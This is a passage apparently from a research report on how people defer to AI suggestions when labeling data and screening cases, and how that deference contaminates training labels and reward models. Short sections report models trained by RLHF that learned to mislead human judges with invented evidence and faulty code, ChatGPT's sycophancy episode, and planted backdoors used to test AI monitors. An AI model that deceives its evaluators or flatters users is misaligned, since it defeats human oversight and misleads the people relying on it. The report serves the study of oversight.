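The two suggestions raised accuracy by 17.4 points where the model was right. Where it was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, but the margin of error runs from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 13. Overall, people were right 28.4 percent of the time without help and 38.3 percent with the suggestions, about the same as the model's 37.7 percent.

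Breaking questions into parts didn't clearly help in either group. It suited questions that required people to look up several separate facts, but it failed on the deception tests. In one test, the model split a conversation about gardening into questions about gardening and included none about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

### Adopting a wrong answer and doing worse

On the questions the model got wrong, people who saw its two suggestions adopted one of them 61 percent of the time. Xu and colleagues call this overreliance, and it fits a common definition of the term as accepting a system's output when that output is wrong (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*). But they were no less accurate on these questions than people without help, so there is no evidence of overreliance in the sense used for the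 fact-checking experiment.

The two tests can give different results because people may replace one wrong answer with another. Suppose ten people answer a question with five options. Working alone, three choose the right answer and the other seven are spread across the four wrong ones. When the model suggests a wrong answer, the same three people still choose the right one, but the other seven all choose the suggestion. The number of right answers stays the same even though the suggestion changed which wrong answers people chose.

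The change still matters if a developer combines the answers. Before the suggestion, the right answer would have won a vote, because no wrong answer had more than two supporters. Afterward, it would lose seven to three. The labels would also seem more trustworthy, because more people agree. Measuring each person's accuracy, as both studies mainly do, would not show this.

The adoption figure is also hard to interpret because people saw two suggestions, and one could be right even when the model counted as wrong on a question, which meant that its most common answer across 20 attempts was wrong. This must have happened fairly often, because people who adopted a suggestion on these questions were right 22 percent of the time. Some of the 5.3-point increase may therefore come from people who accepted a correct suggestion, so it isn't good evidence that people caught the model's mistakes. People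 who rejected the suggestions did slightly better, at 29 percent, but they may have known more to begin with.

Xu and colleagues also read through the individual questions and found 15 that most people working alone got right but most of those who saw two wrong suggestions got wrong. Some of these involved judging humor. Others involved tedious logic, where a suggestion may have tempted people to skip the work. In another 18 cases, most people who saw two wrong suggestions still answered correctly, often because one suggestion was close enough to the truth to be easily corrected. Each question had only a few answers, from different people, so some of these changes would happen by chance.

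Differences between the studies could explain why wrong advice clearly lowered accuracy in one and not in the other. Unaided people were right on 61.5 percent of the sentences that the fact-checking assistant got wrong, but on only 19 percent of the questions that GPT-5-mini got wrong, so accuracy had more room to fall in the fact-checking study. Seeing two answers may also have reminded people that the model's answer was uncertain, as the debate display might have done in the earlier study.

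The people "without help" in the second study may also have had AI help, because the instructions let them use the internet and other AI tools as long as they didn't rely on AI alone. Workers may also use AI when researchers haven't given permission. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33 to 46 percent of the workers they hired online to summarize medical abstracts had used a language model. If people in a control group secretly consult a model similar to the one being tested, the measured effect of AI help will be too small. A developer who pays for independent human labels may also be getting a model's opinion without knowing which model it came from.

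### Suggested labels for subjective tasks

Many labeling tasks have no single correct answer, so researchers can't sort the results by whether the model was right, but they can measure how much its suggestions change people's labels. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) used 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 vaccines and community life. Five annotators labeled each excerpt, choosing from 20 themes such as "getting back to normal" and "mistrust or skepticism". A theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

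Some annotators worked alone, and others saw themes suggested by GPT-4. Without suggestions, the majority chose about 40 percent of the themes GPT-4 would have suggested. With suggestions, the majority chose between 81 and 87 percent of them, depending on how the screen presented them. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. Suggestions from Llama, an open model made by Meta, had a smaller but still large effect.

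Majority voting probably magnified the change. As a simple model, suppose each of five annotators independently has the same probability, p, of choosing a theme that GPT-4 suggests. The probability that at least three of them choose it is:

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If p rises from 45 to 70 percent, the chance that a majority chooses the theme rises from about 41 to about 84 percent. A 25-point shift in individual choices thus produces a 43-point shift in the final labels. Using several annotators doesn't cancel out an influence that pushes all of them the same way.

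The suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude from the labels. Without suggestions, labelers applied "basing decisions on data" to 4 of the 200 excerpts, making it the rarest personal motive for getting vaccinated. With suggestions, the count rose to 19, and it tied for the second most common motive.

The annotators also agreed with one another more when the screen highlighted GPT-4's themes in advance. All five unanimously chose 38 percent of those themes, compared with 8 percent when they worked alone. Agreement among annotators, which researchers usually treat as a sign of reliable labels, is much weaker evidence of reliability if everyone saw the same suggestions.

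GPT-4's suggestions didn't save time. Annotators spent an average of 54 seconds on an excerpt without suggestions and between 66 and 79 seconds with them, although some of the extra time went on a question about how helpful the suggestions were. With suggestions, annotators felt more confident and said they understood the task better. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often as they did without suggestions, so they had not stopped reading altogether.

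This doesn't prove that the labels got worse. The unaided annotators often disagreed with one another, and GPT-4 may have noticed themes that they missed. But the labels made with GPT-4's help were a poor test of GPT-4. Schroeder and colleagues scored the same GPT-4 themes against both sets of human labels using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes wrong and missing labels. The average score was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against those from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions.

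A developer who reported the higher score would be relying on contaminated labels. Some evaluation software comes close to this. *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026) describes a tool in which one language model judges the answers of another. Human reviewers label a sample of the answers to check whether the automated judge can be trusted, but they see labels proposed by a first-pass model judge while they work. To reduce automation bias, the tool makes reviewers pick each label from a list instead of clicking to approve the judge's. That may help a little, but people in two of Schroeder and colleagues' conditions also had to choose every label themselves, and they still followed most of the suggestions.

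### Which planted mistakes annotators caught

In factual labeling tasks, researchers can plant mistakes and count how many people catch them. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. Each figure supposedly came from an AI system, and the annotator had to say whether it was correct. The researchers wrote the wrong figures themselves, copying the kinds of mistakes that language models had made on the same task.

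Annotators caught 82 percent of figures that were mistyped (for example, with two digits swapped) or invented. They caught about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 percent of figures that were in the right place but broke one of the task's rules about which emissions to count.

A misunderstanding of the rules is at least as likely as deference to explain the low figure. One table had a correct value that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the difference between two ways of measuring emissions from electricity. Only 21 percent of annotators accepted it, so most were willing to contradict the AI system when they thought they had a reason. Every annotator saw a suggestion, so there is no unaided group to compare them with, and the question remains unsettled.

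Even so, people caught most of the mistakes they could find by comparing two numbers, but few of those that required knowledge they lacked. More time might not have helped much, because they spent about as long on wrong suggestions as on correct ones.

Beck and colleagues also required half of the annotators to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. These annotators rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and right. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher than the other group's (68 percent compared with 66), but the difference disappeared after adjusting for the annotators' characteristics. A small extra task can therefore lead people to catch fewer errors without lowering their overall accuracy. Allegheny's staff had similar extra work when they overrode a flag.

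Other changes made no clear difference. Annotators whose first three suggestions were all wrong were no better at catching later mistakes than those whose first three were all right. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of annotators didn't help either, which matches the fact-checking experiment.

Attitudes to AI seemed to matter more. About 1,200 of the annotators had answered a survey about these attitudes a week earlier. Those who were more skeptical of AI caught more mistakes and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct suggestions. The researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so something else about the skeptics may explain the difference.

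Most of these participants were not experts, but experts can miss AI errors too. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) studied specialists who mark brief awakenings in sleep recordings. On average, they couldn't reliably tell the AI system's correct marks from its incorrect ones. One specialist who used the system to check finished work missed fewer awakenings than any other specialist, but also added many false ones, mostly at the system's suggestion. When the same person had the system's marks from the beginning, they checked only those marks and skipped the rest of the recording, so they would have missed any awakening the system missed.

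In both the sleep study and the fact-checking study, suggestions seemed to sway people more when they came with an explanation. A more modest kind of help is to show people where the model is unsure and leave the judgment to them. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) tested this with 120 people correcting the boxes a model had drawn around objects in street scenes. People who could see the model's uncertainty produced better boxes, but the difference was no longer significant after adjusting for the quality of the model's original boxes.

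### Written critiques and combined performance

An older idea is to have a model list the faults in an answer and leave the overall verdict to a person. In *Self-Critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators*, Saunders and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained a model to criticize summaries of short texts. People who read its critiques found about 50 percent more flaws than people without them, including flaws that other people had planted. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024), also at OpenAI, trained a model to criticize computer code. It found more bugs than the people OpenAI paid to review code.

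Critiques carry a different risk from verdicts because they mainly push people toward finding fault. They should reduce omission errors, but an invented bug may lead a reviewer to reject good code. In McAleese and colleagues' experiment, people working with the critic reported fewer invented bugs than the critic did alone. However, Jain and colleagues point out in their review of earlier work that the combination did not outperform the critic overall. Reviewers may also look less carefully for faults that a critique doesn't mention, which would not show up in the total number of flaws found.

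Similar results are common in other fields. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two working alone. This is a demanding standard. If a person's accuracy rises from 70 to 80 percent with help from a system that is 85 percent accurate alone, the person has benefited, but the pair is still less accurate than the system.

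Combinations did better when the person alone was more accurate than the system. When the system is more accurate, the person has to catch enough of its mistakes to make up for the correct verdicts they overrule. Routing by confidence is meant to find the cases where people are still more accurate. It worked for fact-checking, where unaided people beat the assistant by about 11 points on low-confidence sentences. It made almost no difference in the broader set of tests, where the low-confidence questions were usually too hard for people as well.

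The pooled average doesn't measure over-reliance, because a person working with an AI system can do worse than the system alone either by accepting too many of its mistakes or by rejecting too many of its correct answers. These two problems need nearly opposite remedies, and telling them apart requires results split by whether the system was right.

### Approving an agent's requests

Software developers, like paid labelers, now check AI output. They use agents, AI systems that carry out a task by running commands on a computer, and an agent may ask the user's permission before each step. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users of its coding agent approved 97 percent of these requests but rejected 39 percent of the overall plans the agent presented.

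Anthropic takes the 97 percent approval rate as a sign that many users approve requests without reading them. That may well be true, but the rate alone can't establish it. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 30 of them are harmful. A careful user who rejects exactly those 30 and a careless user who rejects 30 at random both have an approval rate of 97 percent, but the careless user will stop only about one of the harmful requests.

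Approval doesn't prove deference either, because users might have run many of the commands anyway. The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that the same users are willing to push back. But plans leave more room for differences of taste, so rejecting one may only mean that the user wants a different approach.

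## How deferred judgments enter training data and trained models

If a model influences someone's decision and that decision is used to train another model, the new model may learn the earlier one's mistakes as if they were human judgment. This can happen directly in AI development, where people's labels are the training data. The hotline tools are trained on what happened to families after screening, so a screener's deference affects the next model mainly by changing which families have outcomes to train on.

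### Families without an outcome

Vaithianathan and colleagues had 82,211 records from 2010 to 2014 for the second version of the Allegheny tool, but they built the model from only the 45,801 in which staff had screened the child in. Nobody knows whether an investigation would have led to foster care in the other 44 percent.

When a human decision determines which cases have an observed outcome, researchers call it the selective labels problem. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) describes it with three symbols. X is the information about a referral available to the model, D = 1 if staff screened the referral in, and Y = 1 if a placement followed. The developers want P(Y = 1 | X), the probability of placement for any family with that record. From the data, they can estimate P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the probability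 among families that staff chose to investigate.

The placement rate among investigated referrals can be far from the rate that would result if every referral were investigated. For example, 100 referrals might look identical to the model, but the screeners have heard the calls and investigate only the 20 most alarming. If 8 of those 20 children enter foster care, the model learns a risk of 40 percent. If investigating the other 80 would have led to only 4 more placements, the correct figure for all 100 is 12 percent.

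Deference can reduce this error. If screeners had ignored the calls and investigated a fifth of these families, they would have produced a fairer sample but helped fewer children. Deference does its damage at low scores. If staff close every referral that scores below 5, no investigation can reveal that some of those scores were wrong, and the next model has no data to correct them.

A common statistical remedy gives extra weight to the kinds of family that staff rarely investigate. If a family with a one in four chance of investigation is investigated, its outcome counts four times. This works only if every kind of family has some chance of being investigated, a condition called positivity, because otherwise there is no outcome to weight. Experienced workers can easily violate positivity by agreeing on which calls to close. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*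 (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) warned that standard corrections often fail on selective labels even if the model has all the information that the workers had.

The 2021 paper proposes filling the gap in training labels with workers' decisions. When a second model can confidently predict a decision, and no single worker's habits drive that prediction, the method uses the decision as the label. For other cases, it uses the observed outcome. On child welfare hotline data, this improved precision for cases that workers treated as high risk but that a model trained on placements tended to miss.

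The method assumes that workers are right when they agree, but De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that shared biases could also produce agreement. Seeing the same risk score could have the same effect. If every screener had seen the same low score, the method might treat the resulting agreement as expertise and train the new model to reproduce the old model's predictions.

Another proposal relies on disagreement among workers. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) points out that a case with no observed outcome under one decision-maker might have had one under another. If cases are assigned to workers more or less at random, comparing strict screeners with lenient ones recovers some of the missing information. But according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, the county adopted the tool partly to make screeners more consistent. Consistency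 is good for families whose treatment would otherwise depend on who took the call, but it reduces the disagreement this method needs.

Deference can also speed up or slow down the discovery that a deployed model has become less accurate. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) simulated clinicians with different levels of trust in a model, and a monitor that tracked the patients who received only standard care. As trust rose, more of those patients had low predicted risks. In one simulation, the true risks of low-risk patients had changed a lot, so higher trust gave the monitor more informative cases. In another, only high-risk patients had changed much, so higher trust gave it more patients whose risks had hardly changed.

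### Predicting the agency's own decisions

Even if the outcome were known for every family, the tool would still be predicting the agency's own removals, as Gerchick and colleagues object. Their full audit report, the ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details*, adds that the tool also influences those removals, which makes its accuracy hard to judge. A high score makes an investigation more likely, which makes a removal more likely, and the removal then counts as evidence that the score was right.

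This loop could not have affected the second version's training data, because Vaithianathan and colleagues followed those children only until July 2016, the month before the launch, and no screener had seen a score by then. The loop is a problem for any version trained on later records, and for anyone who measures accuracy using post-launch outcomes.

The inputs can carry a mistake forward too. The first two versions used families' child welfare records, so an investigation that staff opened because of a mistaken score might raise the family's next score. The ACLU similarly objects to inputs that never expire, such as whether a parent has ever been in the county jail. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group, its partner in the audit, writes in *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* that such families are "forever seen as riskier to their children".

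The developers accept as valid the concern that the scores predict the child welfare system's response instead of the child's underlying risk. They respond by comparing the scores with records from UPMC Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, which most children in the county use. If high-scoring children also have more injuries in those records, the score must reflect something besides how the agency tends to respond.

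The table gives the odds of each kind of hospital visit after a high-risk referral, relative to the odds after other referrals. The developers included cancer as a placebo because child abuse does not cause it.

| Reason for the visit | All children | Black children | Non-Black children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Abusive injury | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
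| Cancer | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

The first three rows support the developers, although the association is weaker for Black children in each of them. Cancer, the placebo outcome, is a problem among non-Black children. Its odds ratio is about as large as the one for abusive injury, and its 95 percent confidence interval, from 1.16 to 2.43, excludes 1. The developers saw no strong correlation between cancer and the scores, which is fair for all the children combined. The result for non-Black children could be due to chance. It could also mean that high-scoring families use this hospital more for many reasons, in which case the odds ratios for injuries are somewhat too high.

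The Colorado trial offers better evidence for the same defense. Using statewide records that the developers did not have, Grimon and Mills found that children with higher scores had more of the hospital visits associated with maltreatment. The pattern held in the control group, so the scores could not have caused it by influencing investigations. Placement therefore seems to be a usable sign of danger to children, and Grimon and Mills describe it as one of the more reliable signs in an agency's own records.

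Placement is still an incomplete sign that a child needed help. If an investigator arranges drug treatment for a mother and her child stays safely at home, the record shows no placement, just as it would if nothing had been wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues worry that an agency guided by a model that predicts placement could drift toward visiting only the families it expects to separate. Children who could benefit from other services would then go without them, and families would have more reason to see the agency as an adversary.

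### Keeping the score from investigators

In the Colorado trial, as in Allegheny County, the tool was not available to the investigators who visited the home and decided whether to recommend services or, in extreme cases, removal of the child. An investigator could have found the score in the team's notes or sat in on the discussion, but Grimon and Mills heard of no case where one had consulted it for a visit. They also found no marked change in how investigators behaved.

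Keeping the score from investigators prevents the most direct contamination of the training data. An investigator who knew that a family had scored 20 might read an untidy kitchen as neglect, and the resulting removal would enter the next model's training data as evidence that the score was correct. An investigator who doesn't know the score can still reach a conclusion that contradicts it. Withholding the score doesn't prevent selection bias, because the score has already influenced which families investigators visit.

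A screening agency can separate the two roles because it employs different people for them. In most of the assisted labeling experiments described earlier, the same person sees the model's output and writes the label.

### A labeler who sometimes copies

A simple model shows what this can do to a set of labels. A second AI model gives a verdict on each answer, right or wrong, and the verdict is correct with probability p. The labeler copies the verdict with probability d, and otherwise judges the answer alone with accuracy a. Then:

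label accuracy = d × p + (1 − d) × a

catch rate = (1 − d) × a

When a labeler copies the verdict, the label is correct whenever the verdict is, which gives the first term of the accuracy. Copying never catches a wrong verdict, so only the labeler's own judgments count toward the catch rate.

In this hypothetical example, the verdict is right 90 percent of the time and the labeler, working alone, is right 80 percent of the time. The table shows 1,000 answers, first with no copying and then with d = 0.5.

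| | Correct labels, working alone | Correct labels, copying half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict right (900 answers) | 720 | 810 |
| Verdict wrong (100 answers) | 80 | 40 |
| All answers | 800 | 850 |

Accuracy rises from 80 to 85 percent, but the catch rate falls from 80 to 40 percent. A developer who compared the labels with a small set of known answers would see the higher accuracy and might well adopt the verdicts permanently.

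Hiring more labelers helps much less when they tend to copy the verdict they are checking. If three labelers work independently and each catches 80 percent of wrong verdicts, their majority will overturn a wrong verdict about 90 percent of the time. This falls to about 35 percent if copying lowers each labeler's catch rate to 40 percent. The majority's overall accuracy is about the same in both cases, 90 percent without copying and 91 percent with it, so measuring overall accuracy would not reveal the difference.

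An audit based on these labels would also be slow to detect a decline in the verdicts' accuracy. Suppose accuracy drops from 90 to 60 percent. Labelers working alone would agree with 74 percent of the verdicts before the drop and 56 percent after it. Labelers who copy the verdict half the time would agree with 87 percent before and 78 percent after, so the apparent decline shrinks from 18 points to 9.

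The model is heavily simplified. In it, labelers copy a verdict just as often when it is wrong, whereas real people may hesitate if a verdict looks strange. Labelers who judge for themselves are equally accurate whether the verdict is right or wrong, though answers that fool an AI model are often hard for people too. The three labelers also decide separately whether to copy. If they all copied on the same half of the answers, their majority would catch 45 percent of the wrong verdicts instead of 35 percent.

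Reading the assistant's quotations may improve a labeler's own judgment and so raise a. On an easy task, this cannot make up for much copying. If labelers catch 80 percent of wrong verdicts alone but copy the assistant half the time (d = 0.5), they would catch only 50 percent even if their own judgment became perfect. On a hard task with the same amount of copying, quotations that raised a from 0.4 to 0.9 would increase the catch rate from the 40 percent labelers manage alone to 45 percent.

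### Labels made by correcting a model's output

Linguists faced this problem long before chatbots, when they built test sets for parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence. They often had people correct a parser's output instead of analyzing sentences from scratch. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) examined how this affected the test sets. They made three answer keys for each of 360 sentences. For one key, a person analyzed the sentence from scratch and a second person reviewed the result. For each of the other two, a person corrected the output of a different parser, Turbo or RBG, without knowing where it came from.

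The table shows each parser's score against each key, as the percentage of words for which the parser identified both the grammatical link and its type.

| Answer key | Turbo | RBG |
|---|---|---|
| Made from scratch | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Corrected from Turbo's output | 89.2 | 84.9 |
| Corrected from RBG's output | 84.4 | 87.9 |

The parsers scored equally well against the independent key. Each beat the other on the key made from its own output. Both also scored higher on the key made from the other's output than on the independent key, because the two parsers made some of the same choices and people left many of those choices unchanged.

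Suggestions seem to have lowered the quality of the labels here, though they don't always do so. When judges compared the labels without knowing their origin, they preferred those made from scratch in 57 to 64 percent of the disagreements. Most of the difference came from choices that only one parser had made and a reviewer had approved, where the judges preferred the labels made from scratch 74 to 85 percent of the time. Where both parsers had made the same choice, the judges were almost evenly split. The five annotators had trained for two months and then annotated for five more, so inexperience is a poor explanation for the lower quality.

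*The LLM Effect* (2024) found a similar influence on expert annotators. Their labels matched a language model's 43.9 percent of the time when they worked alone and 71.5 percent of the time when they could see its suggestions.

But Schulz, Meyer and colleagues (2019) found no noteworthy bias when they gave suggestions to some of the medical and teaching experts marking steps of reasoning in students' texts (*Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains*). When experts unknowingly labeled some texts a second time, those with suggestions were about as consistent with their earlier work as those without. The experts had already labeled hundreds of texts unaided and were told to accept a suggestion only if they would have made the same choice themselves. The suggestions were also visibly mediocre, which probably made them easier to reject. With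 only nine experts across the two fields, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

*More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026) tested for bias in labels of hateful posts by having its annotators label 500 new examples without the model's hints. They agreed with one another about as much as before. Kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, was 0.57 without hints and 0.59 with them. The paper concludes that the hints did little to reinforce the model's tendencies.

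That is mildly reassuring, since people who copy the same hints should agree more. In the copying example, agreement between two labelers would rise from 68 to 79 percent. But comparing the labels with the hints would have been a more direct test. The annotators had also worked with hints first, so they may have kept interpreting such posts as the model did.

### From labels to a reward model

The standard way to train a reward model goes back to a formula by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, which turns a difference in scores into a probability of preference. If r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for two answers, then:

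P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 points for A gives about 88 percent. For each comparison, the training procedure computes a loss:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen answer) − r(rejected answer))

The loss is large when the reward model scores the rejected answer higher, and training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss. If many labelers compare the same two answers, A and B, and a fraction q of them choose A, the average loss is lowest when r(A) − r(B) = log(q / (1 − q)). The reward model gets information about the truth of the answers only through q.

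Suppose A is the better answer and 80 percent of labelers would choose it on their own. The table shows how two kinds of error change what the reward model learns.

| What happens to the labels | Share choosing A | Best-fitting score gap |
|---|---|---|
| No errors added | 0.80 | +1.39 |
| One label in five flips at random | 0.68 | +0.75 |
| Labelers copy a verdict for A half the time | 0.90 | +2.20 |
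| Labelers copy a verdict for B half the time | 0.40 | −0.41 |

Random flips turn some votes for A into votes for B and a smaller number the other way, which leaves A with 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of the votes. A's lead shrinks, but A stays ahead at any flip rate below one half, so a developer with enough comparisons can still recover the right order. Copying a wrong verdict leaves A with only 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 of the votes, so B moves ahead. Training on more labels of the same kind only makes the reward model score B above A more reliably.

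A wrong verdict can reverse the majority preference with less copying when labelers are closely divided. If 80 percent of labelers would choose A on their own, the majority switches to B once they copy a wrong verdict more than 37.5 percent of the time. If only 60 percent would choose A, the threshold is about 17 percent. Developers are most tempted to show labelers a verdict on hard comparisons, where a wrong one can most easily reverse the result.

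Wrong verdicts on a few scattered pairs may do little harm, because a reward model has to generalize. Consider a large group of similar comparisons in which the verdict is right 90 percent of the time. If 90 percent of raters choose the better answer when the verdict is right and 40 percent do when it is wrong, the average share is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85. A reward model that cannot tell which cases had wrong verdicts will learn the right preference for the whole group. Wrong verdicts are more dangerous when they have something in common. If the assistant tends to approve answers with invented references, the reward model can learn to favor such references, and the language model can then learn to supply them.

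### What training experiments have found

Researchers have trained models on faulty labels in several ways, but seldom on labels that people made while looking at a model's verdict. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns, Pavel Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI had a small model label data and trained a much larger model on those labels. They then measured how far the larger model had closed the gap in performance between the small model and a large model trained on correct labels.

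On standard language tasks, GPT-4 closed about half of the gap when it learned from a teacher roughly as capable as GPT-2, and nearly 80 percent when the training method also reinforced its own confident answers. A student can become more accurate than the labels it learned from. But in the reward-modeling tests, which matter most here, students usually closed only about 10 percent of the gap.

Burns and colleagues also cautioned that future models might imitate human errors more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's errors. This may apply to labels that people copied from an AI assistant. The assistant would be about as capable as the student, and perhaps an earlier version of it, so the student should easily reproduce its mistakes. The student might also already be inclined to make the same mistakes, in which case its confidence in its own answers would not counteract the wrong labels.

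Systematic errors in human judgments can grow when a language model is trained on those judgments. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then had a few minutes to judge each answer. Training made people more likely to approve the answers, but the answers did not become more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. The models had learned, for example, to present selective or invented evidence and to write faulty programs that passed simple tests.

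The experiment shows that training can find and exploit a consistent weakness in human judgment. A habit of accepting a known assistant's verdicts would be such a weakness, but the experiment did not test deference in this report's sense because its judges saw no verdict from a second model. Some details are also dated because the models were small by current standards.

Something similar happened in a commercial product in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. The users' ratings leaned in a consistent direction, and the model learned that pattern even though the users were not copying anyone's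 verdict.

Shashwat Goel and colleagues address shared mistakes more directly in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, also from 2025. They found that language models acting as judges favored models whose mistakes resembled their own, and that a stronger model trained on a weaker one's labels improved more when the two had different knowledge. They also found that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved. If so, an assistant will increasingly misjudge the same answers that the model in training gets wrong, and a labeler who copies its verdicts will fail to provide an independent opinion where one is most needed.

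No published study appears to have tested the effect of deference on reward models directly, by training two identical models on the same comparisons, one with labels from people who had seen a model's verdict and one with labels from people who had not. This section's estimates of that effect therefore come from arithmetic and from experiments with other kinds of error.

The nearest equivalent used a small text classifier. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, Tilman Beck (not the Beck who studied the emissions figures), Lee and colleagues (2021) had 21 students label tweets by whether they supported or opposed government measures. Seven students worked alone, and the others saw suggestions from a model trained on 200 tweets that experts had labeled. They then trained classifiers on each group's labels and tested how well the classifiers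 transferred to the other groups. They concluded that the labels were of good quality.

On 60 tweets with expert labels, students who saw the model's suggestions were right 91 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for students working alone. But those 60 tweets came from the 200 the researchers had used to build the suggestion model, and its suggestions for them matched the experts' labels 97 percent of the time. On expert-labeled tweets held back from its training, the model was right only about 68 percent of the time.

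In the copying model, students would have to copy about three-quarters of such accurate suggestions to raise their accuracy from 71 to 91 percent. At that rate, their labels for new tweets would be about 69 percent accurate, slightly worse than those of the students who worked alone. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because Beck and colleagues found that students could generally still think critically about a suggestion. One student accepted almost every suggestion and spent less than a second on each tweet, which was too little time to think critically. The researchers noticed this speed and removed the student's labels from the data.

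## Ways to measure deference and keep some judgments independent

A labeling team can measure how much its labelers defer to a model by hiding the model's advice on some items. It can also plant mistakes in the advice, ask labelers for their judgment before showing them the advice, and keep a small set of labels from people who never saw it.

### Hiding the model's opinion at random

The labeling software picks a random share of items, say one in twenty, and leaves the model's verdict off the screen. The team then works out how often labelers agree with the verdict when it is hidden (g0) and when it is shown (g1). In the copying model from the previous section, labelers copy a shown verdict with probability d and otherwise agree with it as often as they would have anyway:

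g1 = d + (1 − d) × g0

Rearranging gives the copying rate:

d = (g1 − g0) / (1 − g0)

In that section's example, labelers working alone agreed with 74 percent of the verdicts, and those who could see the verdicts agreed with 87 percent. The formula gives 0.13 / 0.26 = 0.5, the copying rate the example assumed.

Verdicts are hidden at random, so any rise in agreement beyond chance variation must come from the display. But the display can also raise agreement by helping labelers judge more accurately. Suppose labelers copy nothing, but quotations shown beside the verdict raise their accuracy from 80 to about 96 percent. If the verdict is right 90 percent of the time, they will also agree with 87 percent of verdicts, and the formula will again give 0.5. These labelers would catch 96 percent of the wrong verdicts, compared with 40 percent for the labelers who copy.

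To tell the two apart, the team has to find out which verdicts were wrong, for example by paying experts to judge a sample of items. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) avoids this problem by using questions that its model almost always answered incorrectly, so following the advice could not be sensible. People who could get the advice were less willing to say they didn't know. A labeling team should therefore offer a "can't tell" option and track how often people use it. A labeler who would have chosen that option without the advice, but instead accepts a wrong verdict, has been influenced even though they had no correct answer to give up.

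This procedure requires many items with known answers, because the catch rate is measured only on the model's errors. If the model errs on 10 percent of items, 1,000 items contain about 100 errors. A catch rate of 40 percent measured on 100 errors has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 30 to 50 percent. That is precise enough to reveal a fall from 80 to 40 percent. To have a good chance of detecting a fall from 80 to 70 percent, the team would need about 290 errors with the verdict hidden and another 290 with it shown, or roughly 5,800 items in all. The number of items needed grows as the model improves, because a model that errs on 1 percent of items makes only about 10 errors in 1,000.

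The comparison can also underestimate d. Labelers who see the model's verdict on 95 percent of items may learn to judge as the model does, which raises their agreement with it on the items where its verdict is hidden. The team could instead hide every verdict from some labelers, but it would then need more labelers because people differ in skill.

### Planting errors

A team can measure deference by planting errors whose right answers it already knows. It changes a correct item or writes a false verdict, puts it in the normal queue and counts how many labelers reject it. Planting one error per hundred items gives 100 errors in a queue of 10,000. The team has to remove the planted errors before it trains anything on the labels.

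*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a test of this kind for companies whose AI agents do much of their research. AI monitors already do most of the reviewing there and pass possible problems to people. The test would measure the share of planted flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, that both the monitors and the people miss. According to the paper, nobody has yet published a comparable test of the human reviewers.

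The share of planted errors that reviewers catch is informative only if those errors resemble the model's real mistakes. In the emissions experiment described earlier, people caught most mistyped figures but few figures that broke a rule of the task, so the overall catch rate depended on the mix of the two. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and gave them to several AI reviewers. The best reviewer found 71 errors, and together they found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. How closely the planted errors match those in real papers is unknown.

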